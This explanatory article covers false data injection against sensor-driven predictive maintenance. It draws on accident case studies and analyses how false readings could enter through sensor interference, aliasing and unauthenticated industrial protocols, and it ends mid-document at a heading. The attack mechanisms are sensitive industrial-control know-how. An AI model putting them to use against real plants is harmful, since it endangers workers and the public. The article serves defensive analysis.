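# Fault injection attacks on sensor-based machine learning in critical infrastructure, and the cost of missed failures

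## What is a fault injection attack on a system that predicts failures?

In machine maintenance, a fault injection attack is the deliberate insertion of false data into a system that judges whether a machine is about to fail. Power stations, railways, airlines and factories judge their machines' health from sensors that measure quantities such as vibration, temperature and pressure, a practice called condition monitoring. Many operators now also feed the readings to machine-learning models and schedule repairs based on the forecasts, which is called predictive maintenance. The monitoring pipeline is the path from the sensor through the controller, network, data store and model to the maintenance decision. An attacker who can write false readings anywhere along this path can change the forecast without touching the machine.

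False readings can make a healthy machine look faulty, which wastes an inspection or a spare part. They can also make a failing machine look healthy, so nobody repairs it. The second error is usually far more dangerous. How much harm it does depends on which other checks on the machine's condition the attacker has left alone, such as a second sensor, a gauge that somebody reads by hand, or an automatic shutdown.

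### One bearing, from first wear to breakdown

Bearings are the standard example in this field because they fail often. *Remaining useful life prediction of rolling bearings* (2024) cites three industry reports that attribute 41, 42 and 51 per cent of induction motor damage to bearings.

*Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin et al., 2024) describes large motor-driven pumps at a US nuclear power plant that circulate river water to carry heat away from the main steam turbine. Sensors on each motor record its current, the temperature of its windings and two bearings, and its vibration along the shaft. The plant stores these readings in its historian, a database of sensor data over time, according to an earlier report on the same pumps, *Machine Learning and Economic Models to Enable Risk-Informed Condition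 Based Maintenance* (Agarwal, Manjunatha et al., 2021).

The vibration spectrum of a healthy bearing shows only the rotation speed of the shaft. *Predicting Bearings' Degradation Stages for Predictive Maintenance in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Juodelyte, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2022) describes how the spectrum changes as the bearing degrades. First the lubricant begins to thin and faint ultrasonic vibrations appear, though a mechanic who opened the bearing might see nothing wrong. Friction then rises, and the bearing's parts start to vibrate at their natural frequencies. Next a defect forms on a ring, a ball or the cage, and the spectrum shows peaks at frequencies characteristic of that defect. Juodelyte and colleagues advise immediate replacement at this stage. In the last stage, severe cracks open, the edges of the defect wear smooth, and random noise hides the characteristic peaks.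 A method that relies only on those peaks may therefore work less well than it did a stage earlier, even though the machine can now break down at any time.

A model has to turn this sequence into a decision. Ksoulos, Bourdalos and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings*, give a fairly transparent example:

1. They fit a simple model to vibration from the first hours of operation, when they assume that every part is sound.
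2. They apply it to each later recording and keep the residual, the difference between the measured value and the value that the model expects. A growing defect shows up there.
3. They combine the size of the residual with the strength of the defect frequencies into one number, the condition indicator.
4. They compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that indicator over the healthy period and declare a fault when it first exceeds μ + 3σ.

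If the healthy indicator follows a normal distribution, about one healthy reading in 740 crosses that threshold by chance. A sensor that reports every ten minutes would therefore raise a false alarm roughly every five days. Engineers can raise the threshold or wait for several crossings in a row, but both delay the warning of a real fault.

After the alarm, the maintenance planner opens a work order, finds the spare bearing and a qualified crew, and schedules the repair for when the plant can run without the pump. The planner seldom sees raw vibration data. At the nuclear plant, the software that Walker and colleagues built shows a proposed fault, each model's confidence in it, the readings that most influenced the result, and how those readings compare with the pump's history. All of this comes from the same stored data, so false readings would distort the explanation as well as the diagnosis.

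### Four maintenance strategies

Repairing a part after it fails is the oldest maintenance strategy, and it still makes sense when the part is cheap and its failure harms nobody. Scheduled maintenance replaces or overhauls a part at a fixed age, whatever its condition. Condition-based maintenance begins when a reading shows deterioration. Predictive maintenance schedules the repair using a forecast of when the deterioration will end in failure. These terms are not used consistently. *SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) treats condition-based and predictive maintenance as the same thing, while other authors count condition-based maintenance as one kind of preventive maintenance.

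The case against fixed maintenance schedules goes back to the airlines. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), a study for the US Defense Department, the United Airlines engineers Nowlan and Heap concluded that complex equipment shows little or no loss of reliability with age unless one type of failure dominates. Replacing it at a fixed age therefore does little to reduce its failure rate. An age limit helps more with a simple part that can fail in only one or two ways.

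A plant's maintenance strategy affects how much an attacker can achieve by falsifying sensor data. Scheduled replacement doesn't depend on sensors, so a false reading can't cancel it. A plant that relies on condition readings instead saves labour and parts but loses that safeguard. Few operators abandon scheduled replacement entirely. The online building guide WBDG recommends a mix of reactive, time-based, condition-based and proactive maintenance, and a plant with such a mix is exposed only where maintenance decisions depend on sensor readings.

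### Diagnosis and prognosis

Diagnosis means identifying which fault the machine has. Walker and colleagues run three models on the pump readings, and each votes for "healthy", "waterbox fouling" (debris from the river) or "diffuser fault" (a fault in the pump). The majority was right in three of four test cases. In the other case, a neural network correctly identified fouling with high confidence, but the other two models outvoted it.

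Prognosis means estimating how long a machine will last. The usual estimate is its remaining useful life (RUL), the predicted time or number of cycles until it needs repair or fails. Karazian and colleagues define RUL as the expected value of T − t, given that the machine has survived until t, where T is the moment of failure and t is now. *Optimising maintenance* (2019) sets out the steps of the international standard ISO 13381: define an end point, establish how severe the damage is now, estimate how fast it is growing, and calculate the time to failure from these.

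Prognosis normally follows diagnosis. Ksoulos and colleagues start their forecast only once the indicator has crossed the healthy threshold. They then estimate how many more readings the bearing will last, assuming that it can stay in its present state or move to a worse one but cannot recover. An attacker who keeps the indicator under the threshold therefore prevents the forecast from starting.

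Forecasts are also uncertain without an attack. Ksoulos and colleagues trained on two bearings and tested on a third. All three were of the same type and had the same kind of fault under the same operating conditions, but they wore in markedly different ways. The forecasts were adequate but conservative. More data would help, but failures are scarce. Some of the pump faults that Walker and colleagues list occurred only once from 2009 to 2020.

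### What a warning is worth

A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Centered Maintenance (RCM)* (2011) manual describes this time as the interval between potential failure, the first detectable evidence of trouble, and functional failure, when the machine no longer does its job. Engineers call it the P-F interval, though "warning interval" is plainer. In the manual's example, a brake pad worn to one sixteenth of an inch still has two years before braking suffers. A yearly inspection will therefore find the worn pad at least a year before then, but an inspection every three years could miss it. The manual also requires that the interval be fairly consistent and long enough for someone to manage the consequences.

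Bearings give much less time. *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation* (Mousaei Shir-Mohammad, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public laboratory run in which a bearing's outer ring failed after 984 recordings at nominal ten-minute intervals, or about 164 hours. The bearing's condition changed stage at 58 per cent and again at 84 per cent of its life, about 68 and 26 hours before the end. A live system would have less warning than these figures suggest, because the paper identified the stages afterwards, using data from the whole run. The figures also do not carry over to other bearings. In another run of the same test series, two bearings passed the first change before 8 per cent of their lives had gone.

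The arithmetic of a useful warning is short. Let I be the warning interval, s the time between readings, d the delay before the model raises an alarm, and L the time that the plant needs to arrange a repair. In the worst case the planner has I − s − d left, and the warning is useful only if

I − s − d ≥ L.

Suppose that I is 68 hours, s is negligible, and a crew and a spare bearing take 48 hours to arrange. The plant can then tolerate a delay of up to 20 hours. An attacker who delays the alarm by a day therefore does the pump as much harm as one who suppresses it entirely, although the records will still show that the model detected the fault.

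### Missed failures and false alarms

A model that sorts machines into healthy and failing can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | Model output: healthy | Model output: failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is healthy** | Correct, no action | False alarm |
| **Machine is failing** | Missed failure | Correct warning |

Most papers summarize this table with one number. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that are correct. The F1 score focuses on the failing class. With W correct warnings, M missed failures and A false alarms, F1 = 2W / (2W + M + A). It ranges from 0 to 1 and gives a missed failure the same weight as a false alarm.

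Suppose that a plant makes 1,000 checks and that the machine is really failing in 20 of them. Three imaginary models score as follows:

| Model | Correct warnings | Missed failures | False alarms | Accuracy | F1, failing class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 0 |
| Cautious | 10 | 10 | 0 | 99.0% | 0.67 |
| Jumpy | 20 | 0 | 20 | 98.0% | 0.67 |

The model that never warns is 98 per cent accurate. The cautious model misses half of the failures and the jumpy model misses none, yet they have the same F1, and the cautious model has the higher accuracy. Some authors compute F1 for each class and average the results, weighted by class size. This can hide even more, because nearly all of the weight falls on healthy machines, and the model that never warns scores 0.97.

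With several fault classes, F1 also drops when a model confuses one fault with another, such as a defect on the inner ring with one on the outer ring. The planner still gets a warning, but with the wrong label. So a paper that reports only a fall in F1 under attack has not shown that the attack hides failures. To show that, it must also report the confusion matrix, the full table of true against predicted classes.

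A detector can also miss failures when no one is attacking it. Walker and colleagues trained an anomaly detector only on healthy pump data. It raises an alarm when readings differ from a model of normal operation by more than a threshold, which they set at the largest error on the training data. The detector caught river debris with moderate success but missed every instance of the diffuser fault.

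### Three meanings of "fault injection"

Engineers have long used "fault injection" to mean a form of testing in which they introduce a fault on purpose, for example by cutting a wire or corrupting a message, to see whether the system can handle it. The people who run the test own the system and want it to keep working.

In hardware security, fault injection means disturbing a chip so that it miscomputes even though its input is genuine. In *BarkBeetle*, Wang, Sander and colleagues (2025) list the common methods, including brief drops in supply voltage, electromagnetic pulses and lasers. They used voltage drops to make a small processor take wrong branches in a decision tree, and reconstructed the secret model from its outputs.

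In predictive maintenance, a fault injection attack feeds false data to a system whose computation still runs correctly. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, uses the term for manipulated data that an attacker inserts at any layer of a condition-based maintenance system, and demonstrates the idea on models that classify bearing faults. Researchers in power systems and control call much the same thing false data injection. The term "fault injection" is slightly misleading here, because the attacker may inject data to conceal a fault.

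These attacks fall into two types, depending on when the false data arrive. An evasion attack changes the inputs to a model that is already trained, for instance by adding a small perturbation to each reading so that the model classifies a worn bearing as healthy. A poisoning attack changes the data from which the model learns. Against the μ + 3σ threshold used by Ksoulos and colleagues, an evasion attack would keep the indicator below the threshold, while a poisoning attack would tamper with the early "healthy" readings used to calculate it, so that the threshold was set too high.

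Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the model and its training data, and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi's experiment assumes a grey-box attacker who knows which features the model uses and has similar training data, but does not know the algorithm. NIST values white-box analysis as a test against the worst case, including an adaptive attacker who also knows the defences and plans around them. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi considers full knowledge unrealistic in practice. Both views can be right, since a defender usually cannot tell how much an intruder has learned.

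### The monitoring model and the protective trip

Many large machines also have a protective trip, an automatic shutdown with its own sensors and logic. It stops the machine as soon as a measurement passes a fixed limit, without needing a forecast or a planner. Planners use a monitoring model, by contrast, to learn over days or weeks that a part is wearing out.

According to *Optimising maintenance*, the end point of a forecast is usually the trip set point, so the remaining useful life is often the time until the trip would act. The bearing tests that Juodelyte and colleagues used had a comparable limit. For safety, the experimenters stopped each run once the acceleration exceeded 20 times that of gravity (20 g), by which point the bearing had reached its final stage of wear.

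A working trip can therefore limit the damage from a successful attack. If false readings prevent the model from detecting a worn pump bearing, the trip may still stop the pump before it is destroyed. The plant then loses the use of the pump without warning, perhaps at a bad time, and has to replace the damaged bearing. The trip only protects against faults that it measures, so a vibration trip offers no protection against a fault that first appears as heat.

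It also holds only if the trip is separate from the model. False values in the historian do not reach a trip with its own sensor and wiring, but if the trip and the model share a sensor, one false signal can cause errors in both. Staff can also provide independent evidence. At the plant that Walker and colleagues studied, the pumps' inlet pressure had no online sensor and staff measured it by hand. A rise in that pressure is one sign of fouling.

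## What happens when the warning of an imminent failure does not come?

Warnings of failure are sometimes lost even when no one has attacked the system, and accident investigators have reconstructed some of these cases almost minute by minute. Four of the best documented accidents involved a railway wheel bearing, a helicopter gearbox, a hydroelectric turbine and a refinery tower, and together they killed 106 people. In each case, an instrument had recorded a sign of trouble before the accident, but the time left to act on it varied widely.

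| Accident | First recorded warning sign | Time from that sign to the accident | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Palestine, US, 2023 | Hot wheel bearing | 41 minutes | 0 |
| Helicopter G-REDL, UK, 2009 | Metal particle in the gearbox | 8 days | 16 |
| Sayano-Shushenskaya, Russia, 2009 | Turbine vibration at the permitted limit | About 5 months | 75 |
| Texas City, US, 2005 | High liquid level in a tower | 10 hours 15 minutes | 15 |

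### East Palestine: a burning bearing below the alarm threshold

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train with 149 cars was crossing eastern Ohio with a wheel bearing that was about to fail. US railways look for such bearings with hot bearing detectors, trackside instruments that measure the temperature of each passing bearing and compare it with that of the air. The train passed three of them in its last 77 minutes. The readings appear in the NTSB's *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Subsequent Hazardous Materials Release*, a digest of the investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board:

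| Detector | Time | Bearing temperature above the air | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | 7:37 pm | 38°F (21°C) | None |
| Salem | 8:13 pm | 103°F (57°C) | Alert to an office in Atlanta |
| East Palestine | 8:52 pm | 253°F (141°C) | Alarm in the locomotive cab |

At the first and last detectors, the bearing at the other end of the same axle was only 20°F (11°C) warmer than the air. The engineer began to slow the train after the alarm, but friction had already worn the end of the axle down to a cone. At about 8:54 pm, 38 cars derailed.

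The Salem reading greatly understated the danger. A detector measures the outside of a bearing, and heat from the inside can take 30 to 60 minutes to get there. A surveillance camera in Salem photographed fire near the bearing 39 minutes before the derailment, so the bearing was burning at about the time the detector registered 103°F.

That reading was high enough to send a noncritical alert to the railway's help desk in Atlanta, but too low to trigger an alarm for the crew. The one analyst on duty was dealing with more urgent alerts and didn't notice this one. According to the NTSB, this lapse made no difference. The analyst told investigators that the rules would have required only monitoring the readings from later detectors, and the next detector was at East Palestine.

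The formula for a useful warning, I − s − d ≥ L, explains why. Counting from the Salem reading, the warning interval I was about 41 minutes, and the time s until the next reading was 39 minutes. That left about two minutes to raise an alarm and stop a train nearly two miles long. If the rules had required a stop at 100°F, the crew would have had about 40 minutes. But a lower threshold also stops more trains with sound bearings, and it can't catch every failure, because a bearing can go from below the alarm temperature to seizure in less than a minute.

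After the accident, the six largest railways promised to place detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop any train with a bearing more than 170°F (94°C) above the air temperature. Fortune (2024) reported that neither measure seemed likely to have prevented this derailment. The Salem reading was 67°F short of the new threshold, and the last two gaps between detectors, 10 and 20 miles, already averaged 15. The US has no federal standards for these detectors, so the railways had set the spacing and thresholds themselves.

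Nobody died in the derailment. Three tank cars broke open and leaked flammable and combustible liquids, which fed a large fire. The authorities ordered everyone within a mile to leave. Norfolk Southern later agreed to a $600 million settlement, according to the television station WPXI, which was only part of the railway's total cost.

The response to the derailment also included what looks like an expensive false alarm. Five of the derailed tank cars held vinyl chloride. The railway's contractors feared that it was polymerizing, a reaction in which molecules join into chains and give off heat, and that a car might explode. On 6 February, three days after the derailment, they blew holes in all five cars and burned the contents. The temperatures they had measured over the previous day never passed 139°F (59°C) and were falling, whereas the relief valves had first opened at about 185°F (85°C).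 The chemical's manufacturer had also told them that polymerization was unlikely.

### G-REDL: 667 warnings that nobody saw

On 1 April 2009 a Super Puma helicopter, registration G-REDL, was carrying 14 passengers and two crew from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen when its main gearbox broke up and the rotor came off. Everyone on board died. Jarvis and Sleight led the inquiry for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Their *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (2011) traced the accident to a fatigue crack in one of eight small gears in the upper part of the gearbox.

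The helicopter had two ways of detecting such a fault, the first of which was vibration monitoring. Eighteen sensors fed a computer that condensed their signals into condition indicators, like the bearing indicator described earlier. One sensor covered the whole upper gear set, for which the computer calculated 98 indicators. Only 18 of these indicators had alarm thresholds, all for gears. None of the bearing indicators had one, although the rim of the cracked gear was also the outer ring of its bearing.

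The second method used magnetic plugs to collect the steel particles that worn gears and bearings shed into the oil. If a particle of about 2.3 mm or more bridges two contacts on a plug for 15 seconds, the system records a warning.

The plug by the upper gears first triggered a warning on 24 March, eight days before the accident. By the end of that day the system had logged 667 warnings, probably because a single particle was barely long enough to bridge the contact and kept making and breaking it. None of the warnings appeared on the engineers' screen. The memory card that carried data from the helicopter to the ground computer held about ten hours of recordings, and the rotors had run for longer than that, so the card probably filled up and didn't close properly. When a card was in that state, the ground computer copied all of the data but displayed no alerts. The operator had seen this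 card fault before but didn't know its full effect.

On 25 March the card closed normally and the warnings appeared. A first inspection of the plugs found nothing. After a second download showed 94 more warnings, an engineer found a particle measuring 2.9 by 0.8 mm. The particle didn't seem unusual, because mechanics had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and that work often leaves particles behind. The operator still planned to replace the gearbox.

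Several mistakes then followed in the course of one afternoon and evening:

- The maintenance manual told engineers who found a particle there to open the upper gear module and collect any others from the magnets inside. The engineers didn't refer to that procedure.
- They telephoned the manufacturer, whose specialist understood that the particles had come from the lower part of the gearbox and gave advice on that basis.
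- The call was partly about an abnormal vibration trend in a different gear. The manufacturer later found that the trend was an error in the ground computer.
- From written descriptions without photographs, the engineers identified the particle as silver or cadmium plating, which the manual classed as "unimportant".

The operator cancelled the gearbox replacement. The particle was in fact a piece of the gear that would fail 36 flying hours later.

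The engineers kept checking the plugs and downloading the data each time the helicopter returned to Aberdeen, and found no more metal. The designers had fitted a ring of magnets just below the upper gears to keep debris out of the rest of the gearbox, but the magnets also made debris less likely to reach a plug.

On the last flight, a cockpit microphone recorded a change in the gearbox's sound, too faint for anyone to hear, 3 minutes and 24 seconds before the first cockpit warning. Twenty-one seconds later the plug by the upper gears triggered again, but this model had no cockpit indicator for it. The crew's first warning was for low oil pressure, and it came less than three seconds after the co-pilot had radioed the company that the helicopter was serviceable. The last radio transmission came 20 seconds after that warning.

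Jarvis and Sleight had GE Aviation test whether a better model would have caught the crack, using an anomaly detector that compared G-REDL's vibration indicators with those of healthy helicopters. The detector flagged nothing connected with the failure. The manufacturer's designers calculated extra indicators from the raw data and found two that had risen in the final weeks, but said they would not have recommended any maintenance on that evidence. Other helicopters had the same problem. In every case of wear on the outer ring of these bearings reviewed between the accident and August 2010, the vibration data showed no change, and only metal in the oil had revealed the damage.

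Laboratory analysis of oil samples might have worked better than the plugs, because it can detect smaller particles. The manufacturer had stopped supporting it in 1986, partly because of its cost, and the investigators recommended adding this analysis or something similar. They pointed to a 1980 Puma crash in Brunei, which killed 12 people after a similar gear failed. Metal had collected on that helicopter's plug for six weeks, but maintenance staff misread the permitted amount because they didn't know a metric term. Investigators later reanalysed the oil samples and found that these could have given a timely warning.

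In 2016 another helicopter of the same family, LN-OJF, crashed in Norway, killing all 13 people on board, after a gear failed in the same part of the gearbox, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*.

### Sayano-Shushenskaya: a turbine kept running at five times the limit

Instruments at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in Siberia gave plenty of warning before a turbine failed. According to the Investigative Committee of Russia, which conducted the criminal inquiry, vibration at a bearing on the station's second turbine reached 840 microns on 17 August 2009, when the maximum allowed was 160. The turbine cover's fastenings gave way, water flooded the machine hall, and 75 people died.

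The fault had been there for months. The station repaired the turbine between January and March 2009, but the Investigative Committee of Russia found that staff did nothing about the vibration during the repair. According to *The Dam Buck Stops Nowhere*, an opinion column in The Moscow Times, the state safety regulator Rostekhnadzor found that the station rated the repaired turbine "satisfactory", that its vibration was at the limit from the day it restarted in March, and that the vibration had increased fourfold by August. Four times the limit would be 640 microns, so the 840-micron figure probably describes a peak on the last day.

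The accounts differ somewhat on who was at fault. The Investigative Committee charged three members of the station's equipment monitoring service, accusing two of deliberately rating the vibration better than it deserved and their head of ignoring its rapid growth. Rostekhnadzor's director, Nikolai Kutin, spread the blame more widely. He said the technical causes had built up over a long time, so the regulator's report named plant managers, company executives and senior officials, according to the trade magazine POWER. The Moscow Times column called much of the report's data a diversion from the core issues.

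In all of these accounts, people had the readings. By August the operators were trying not to use the turbine at all. But on 16 August a fire at Bratsk, another large hydroelectric station, led grid dispatchers to transfer its load to Sayano-Shushenskaya, along with the job of following changes in demand. Overnight Sayano-Shushenskaya's output swung between 2,800 and 4,400 megawatts, according to Water Power Magazine. The second turbine took the largest swings because it had a new control system and was the lead unit.

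By morning, the studs that held the turbine together had failed from metal fatigue. Claims Journal (2009) reported from Kutin's briefing that a 1,500-ton section flew 14 metres into the air. Flooding and short circuits then crippled the whole plant. No automatic shutdown had stopped the turbine as its vibration rose past 160 microns to 840.

### Texas City: a falling reading in a filling tower

The accident at BP's Texas City refinery comes closest to what an attacker would try to produce. In the early hours of 23 March 2005, operators began filling a tower that separates liquid hydrocarbons. The tower normally holds about 6.5 feet of liquid at the bottom, and its level indicator could not measure accurately above 10 feet, according to Video Highlight's *CSB Safety Video*, a summary of a film by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

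At 3:05 am an alarm correctly warned that the level was high, but other alarms that should have sounded did not. Although the tower was overfilling, the indicator showed the level "falling back toward a normal value" from 7:30 am until the explosion at 1:20 pm, as the CSB's lead investigator told reporters (EHS Today, *CSB on Refinery Blast*, 2005).

BP's investigators found that nobody had started to drain liquid from the tower, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*. A tower that takes in liquid and releases none cannot have a falling level, so anyone who compared the flow in with the flow out could have worked out, without a second level sensor, that the indicator was wrong.

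The tower also had protection against excessive pressure, which operated, but it sent the overflow to a drum with a stack that opened to the air. The drum rapidly overfilled, and liquid shot out of the stack, according to a digest by the CSB (2025). The vapour caught fire, probably from the engine of a running vehicle.

Fifteen workers died and 180 people were injured. The CSB called it the worst industrial accident in the US since 1990, and its 2025 digest also records substantial property damage. After interviewing 370 witnesses, the CSB concluded that organizational and safety deficiencies at every level of BP had caused the disaster, so the faulty indicator was one cause among many. The people in the control room had a true warning at 3:05 am, but the false reading later gave them a reason to think the problem had passed.

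### Four ways to lose a warning

These accidents lost their warnings in four different ways, and false readings could reproduce some of them more easily than others.

| How the warning is lost | Clearest example | Could false readings reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Gearbox vibration on G-REDL | Yes in effect, by replacing real readings with healthy ones |
| Signal below the threshold | Bearing temperature at Salem | Yes, by lowering the reading |
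| Wrong signal | Liquid level at Texas City | Yes, directly |
| Signal ignored | Turbine vibration at Sayano-Shushenskaya | Only indirectly |

One accident can involve several of these. G-REDL's vibration sensors showed no sign of the crack, and its engineers misjudged the particle they found. The 667 warnings of 24 March are harder to classify. The data existed, but a software fault kept the warnings off the screen, so the engineers received no signal. An intruder who deleted alerts from a database would have the same effect.

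A false reading does harm only if the true one would have led somebody to act in time. At East Palestine, an attacker could have suppressed the last alarm by lowering the reading by at least 83°F, to the present threshold of 170°F or less. The train would have derailed anyway, because the true alarm came too late. Falsifying the Salem reading would have changed nothing either, since the rules didn't require anyone to stop the train. At Sayano-Shushenskaya, an attacker would have had to hide four fifths of the final vibration to bring the reading within the limit, and the staff were already disregarding it.

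At Texas City a false reading could have made a difference. A careful attacker would want to show a plausible value that drifted towards normal for almost six hours. But the attacker would also have needed to silence the other alarms, which may have had their own sensors, and the operators would have had to ignore the 3:05 am alarm and miss the mismatch between flow in and flow out. Even then, a drum and stack that could contain the overflow would probably have prevented the explosion.

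The most important safeguard on G-REDL was physical. The maintenance programme required engineers to inspect the plug by the upper gears every 25 flying hours, regardless of what the computer showed. If an attacker had erased every electronic warning, engineers could still have found the piece of steel on that plug. The accident would then have happened only if they misidentified the particle, they left the gear module closed, and no more debris reached the plugs. All three did happen, but false data would not have caused any of them.

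False readings might lead people to ignore a true warning, but only indirectly, by producing so many false alarms that people stop taking alarms seriously or have no time for the real one. The accidents offer some support for this. The analyst in Atlanta missed the Salem alert while handling others. The engineers in Aberdeen had often seen harmless particles after a rotor head replacement, and they were also discussing a vibration trend that turned out to be a computer error. This doesn't prove that fewer distractions would have prevented either accident, but defenders shouldn't assume that an attack causing only false alarms does no harm beyond wasted inspections.

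Four accidents can't show how often a lost warning ends in disaster, and the usual outcome is probably much milder than these cases suggest. Investigators write long reports when every safeguard has failed, whereas a failure that a second alarm or an alert mechanic catches may leave only a work order. But an attacker doesn't have to defeat a safeguard that has already broken down. The other alarms at Texas City failed to sound even though no one had tampered with them, and the software fault that hid G-REDL's warnings recurred on a sister helicopter in July 2010, more than a year after the crash.

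## Where in the monitoring pipeline can false readings enter?

False readings can enter at every stage between the machine and the maintenance planner. The point of entry matters because monitoring data mostly flow one way. A value that is false when it leaves the sensor stays false at every later stage and affects every system that relies on that sensor. A value that becomes false in the plant's database can distort the forecasts for many machines, but the controllers and protective trips at earlier stages still use true data. An attacker close to the machine can therefore defeat more of the checks on that machine than one at a later stage, who can reach more machines but leaves more true data intact.

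Engineers often describe these stages with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's computers into levels by their distance from the physical process. The lower levels are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run the process, and the upper levels are ordinary business IT. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) shows where AI fits in this model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all.

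| Purdue level | Equipment | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that look for local anomalies |
| 2 | Supervisory software and operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | Predictive maintenance |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows |

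Predictive maintenance is at level 3 because it usually works on data from the historian, so its forecasts depend on everything at levels 0 to 2. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Enabled Industry 4.0 Prognostics* (Mode, 2020) identifies three entry points for an attack: the physical sensors, the network that carries their readings, and the programs that process the data. Mode compares such an attack to a time bomb, because nothing goes wrong until the machine needs a repair that the forecast has postponed.

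### The sensor

A sensor turns a physical quantity into a small voltage. A circuit then amplifies the voltage, filters it and samples it at regular intervals. The signal is analogue until it is sampled, so passwords and encryption can't protect it before then.

Sound can interfere with some vibration sensors. Many small accelerometers contain a tiny mass on springs and a circuit that measures how it moves. Sound at the mass's natural frequency can shake it directly, and the circuit measures this as movement of the machine. Electromagnetic interference enters through the wiring, because a cable acts as an aerial and a strong radio field induces a voltage in it.

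The interference usually has a much higher frequency than the signal, but it can still affect the reading. An amplifier that doesn't respond in exact proportion to its input turns part of a fast oscillation into a steady offset. Sampling can also make a high frequency look like a low one, which is called aliasing. A circuit that takes *f*ₛ samples a second cannot distinguish a frequency *f* from |*f* − *kf*ₛ|, where *k* is any whole number. At 12,000 samples a second, a 12,100 Hz signal gives the same readings as a 100 Hz vibration. Designers use shielding, and filters ahead of the sampler, to keep high frequencies out, so a sensor's exposure depends on how well these protections work.

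Interference of this kind is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a worn bearing. Suppose that a defect produces a vibration of amplitude A, and that the interference adds amplitude B at the same frequency but shifted by a phase angle φ. The combined amplitude is

√(A² + B² + 2AB cos φ).

If B equals A, the result is smaller than A only when φ lies between 120° and 240°, a third of all possible phases. Averaged over all phases, the interference doubles the vibration power. To hide the defect by cancellation, an attacker would have to track the machine's rotation and keep the interference roughly opposite in phase to the defect's vibration. Strong random noise could mask the peaks that identify a defect, but it would also raise the overall vibration level.

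Temperature readings are easier to falsify in the dangerous direction. Temperature changes slowly, so a steady negative offset keeps the reading below the true temperature for as long as the interference lasts.

An attacker needs to be near the machine to interfere with a sensor's signal, and from there could also loosen the sensor. One source of interference affects one sensor or a few neighbours. It may leave no trace in the digital records, because every computer correctly handled the value it received. A protective trip that uses the same sensor gets the same false signal. Other evidence, such as the motor's current, metal in the oil or a reading from a hand-held gauge, remains accurate.

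### The controller and the field network

Most sensors report to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that controls equipment. Many of the protocols that carry these readings accept a value from any device that sends it in the right format. A typical message contains an address, a value and a checksum, which is computed from the rest of the message. The checksum catches accidental errors, but an attacker can change the value and compute a new checksum.

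Older protocols did not authenticate the sender of a message, which made sense when they were designed. Sensors and controllers shared a cable inside one site, and a device's presence on that cable was proof enough of its identity. The designers cared most about prompt and reliable delivery. Operators later ran the same messages over larger networks, some connected to the internet, often without adding authentication. *Sensor and Process Fingerprinting in ICS* (Ochoa, 2019) lists the lack of authentication at levels 0 and 1 among the reasons a plant needs several layers of defence.

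Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than two decades, according to CISA guidance that the trade publication MeriTalk quoted in February 2026. CISA explained that an attacker can impersonate a device or change a message in transit when the insecure versions are used. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) reports that the agency interviewed plant owners and operators to find out why they had not switched.

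Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* identifies fear of downtime as a major obstacle to adopting these protocols. The fear is reasonable because authentication needs keys or certificates, and an expired certificate can block a correct reading. Controllers also stay in service for decades, and replacing one may mean stopping the process.

Some operators keep the old protocol and add a gateway that authenticates traffic between parts of the network. As Help Net Security points out, this doesn't protect communications beyond the gateway's coverage. The gateway will also authenticate a reading that was already false when it arrived, because it checks who sent the value, and a sensor that is faulty or has been given a false input is still a legitimate sender.

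In *Attacking Fieldbus Communications in ICS*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues demonstrated attacks on the field network of a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. The plant had a complete physical process, industrial communications and supervisory controls.

What such an attack can hide depends on where the value changes. If an attacker alters the message between the sensor and the controller, the controller acts on false data. If the attacker alters only what the controller reports to the operators and the maintenance model, they get false readings while the controller still runs the machine on true ones. Attackers are already interested in the second kind of deception. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) describes an Iran-linked group that rewrote control logic and faked the values on operators' screens.

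The attacker needs access to the plant network or to a controller reachable from the internet. Research at Georgia Tech found that many industrial controllers are exposed to the internet. One intrusion reaches every machine connected to the controller or the affected part of the network. The attack can also be repeated elsewhere because many plants use the same products with the same weaknesses, a problem that CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025) emphasizes. The guide also lists limited logging as a common fault of OT products, so the clearest trace of an attack may be a control program that differs from the engineers' saved copy. A protective trip with its own sensor and wiring still works during such an intrusion.

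### The link to the cloud

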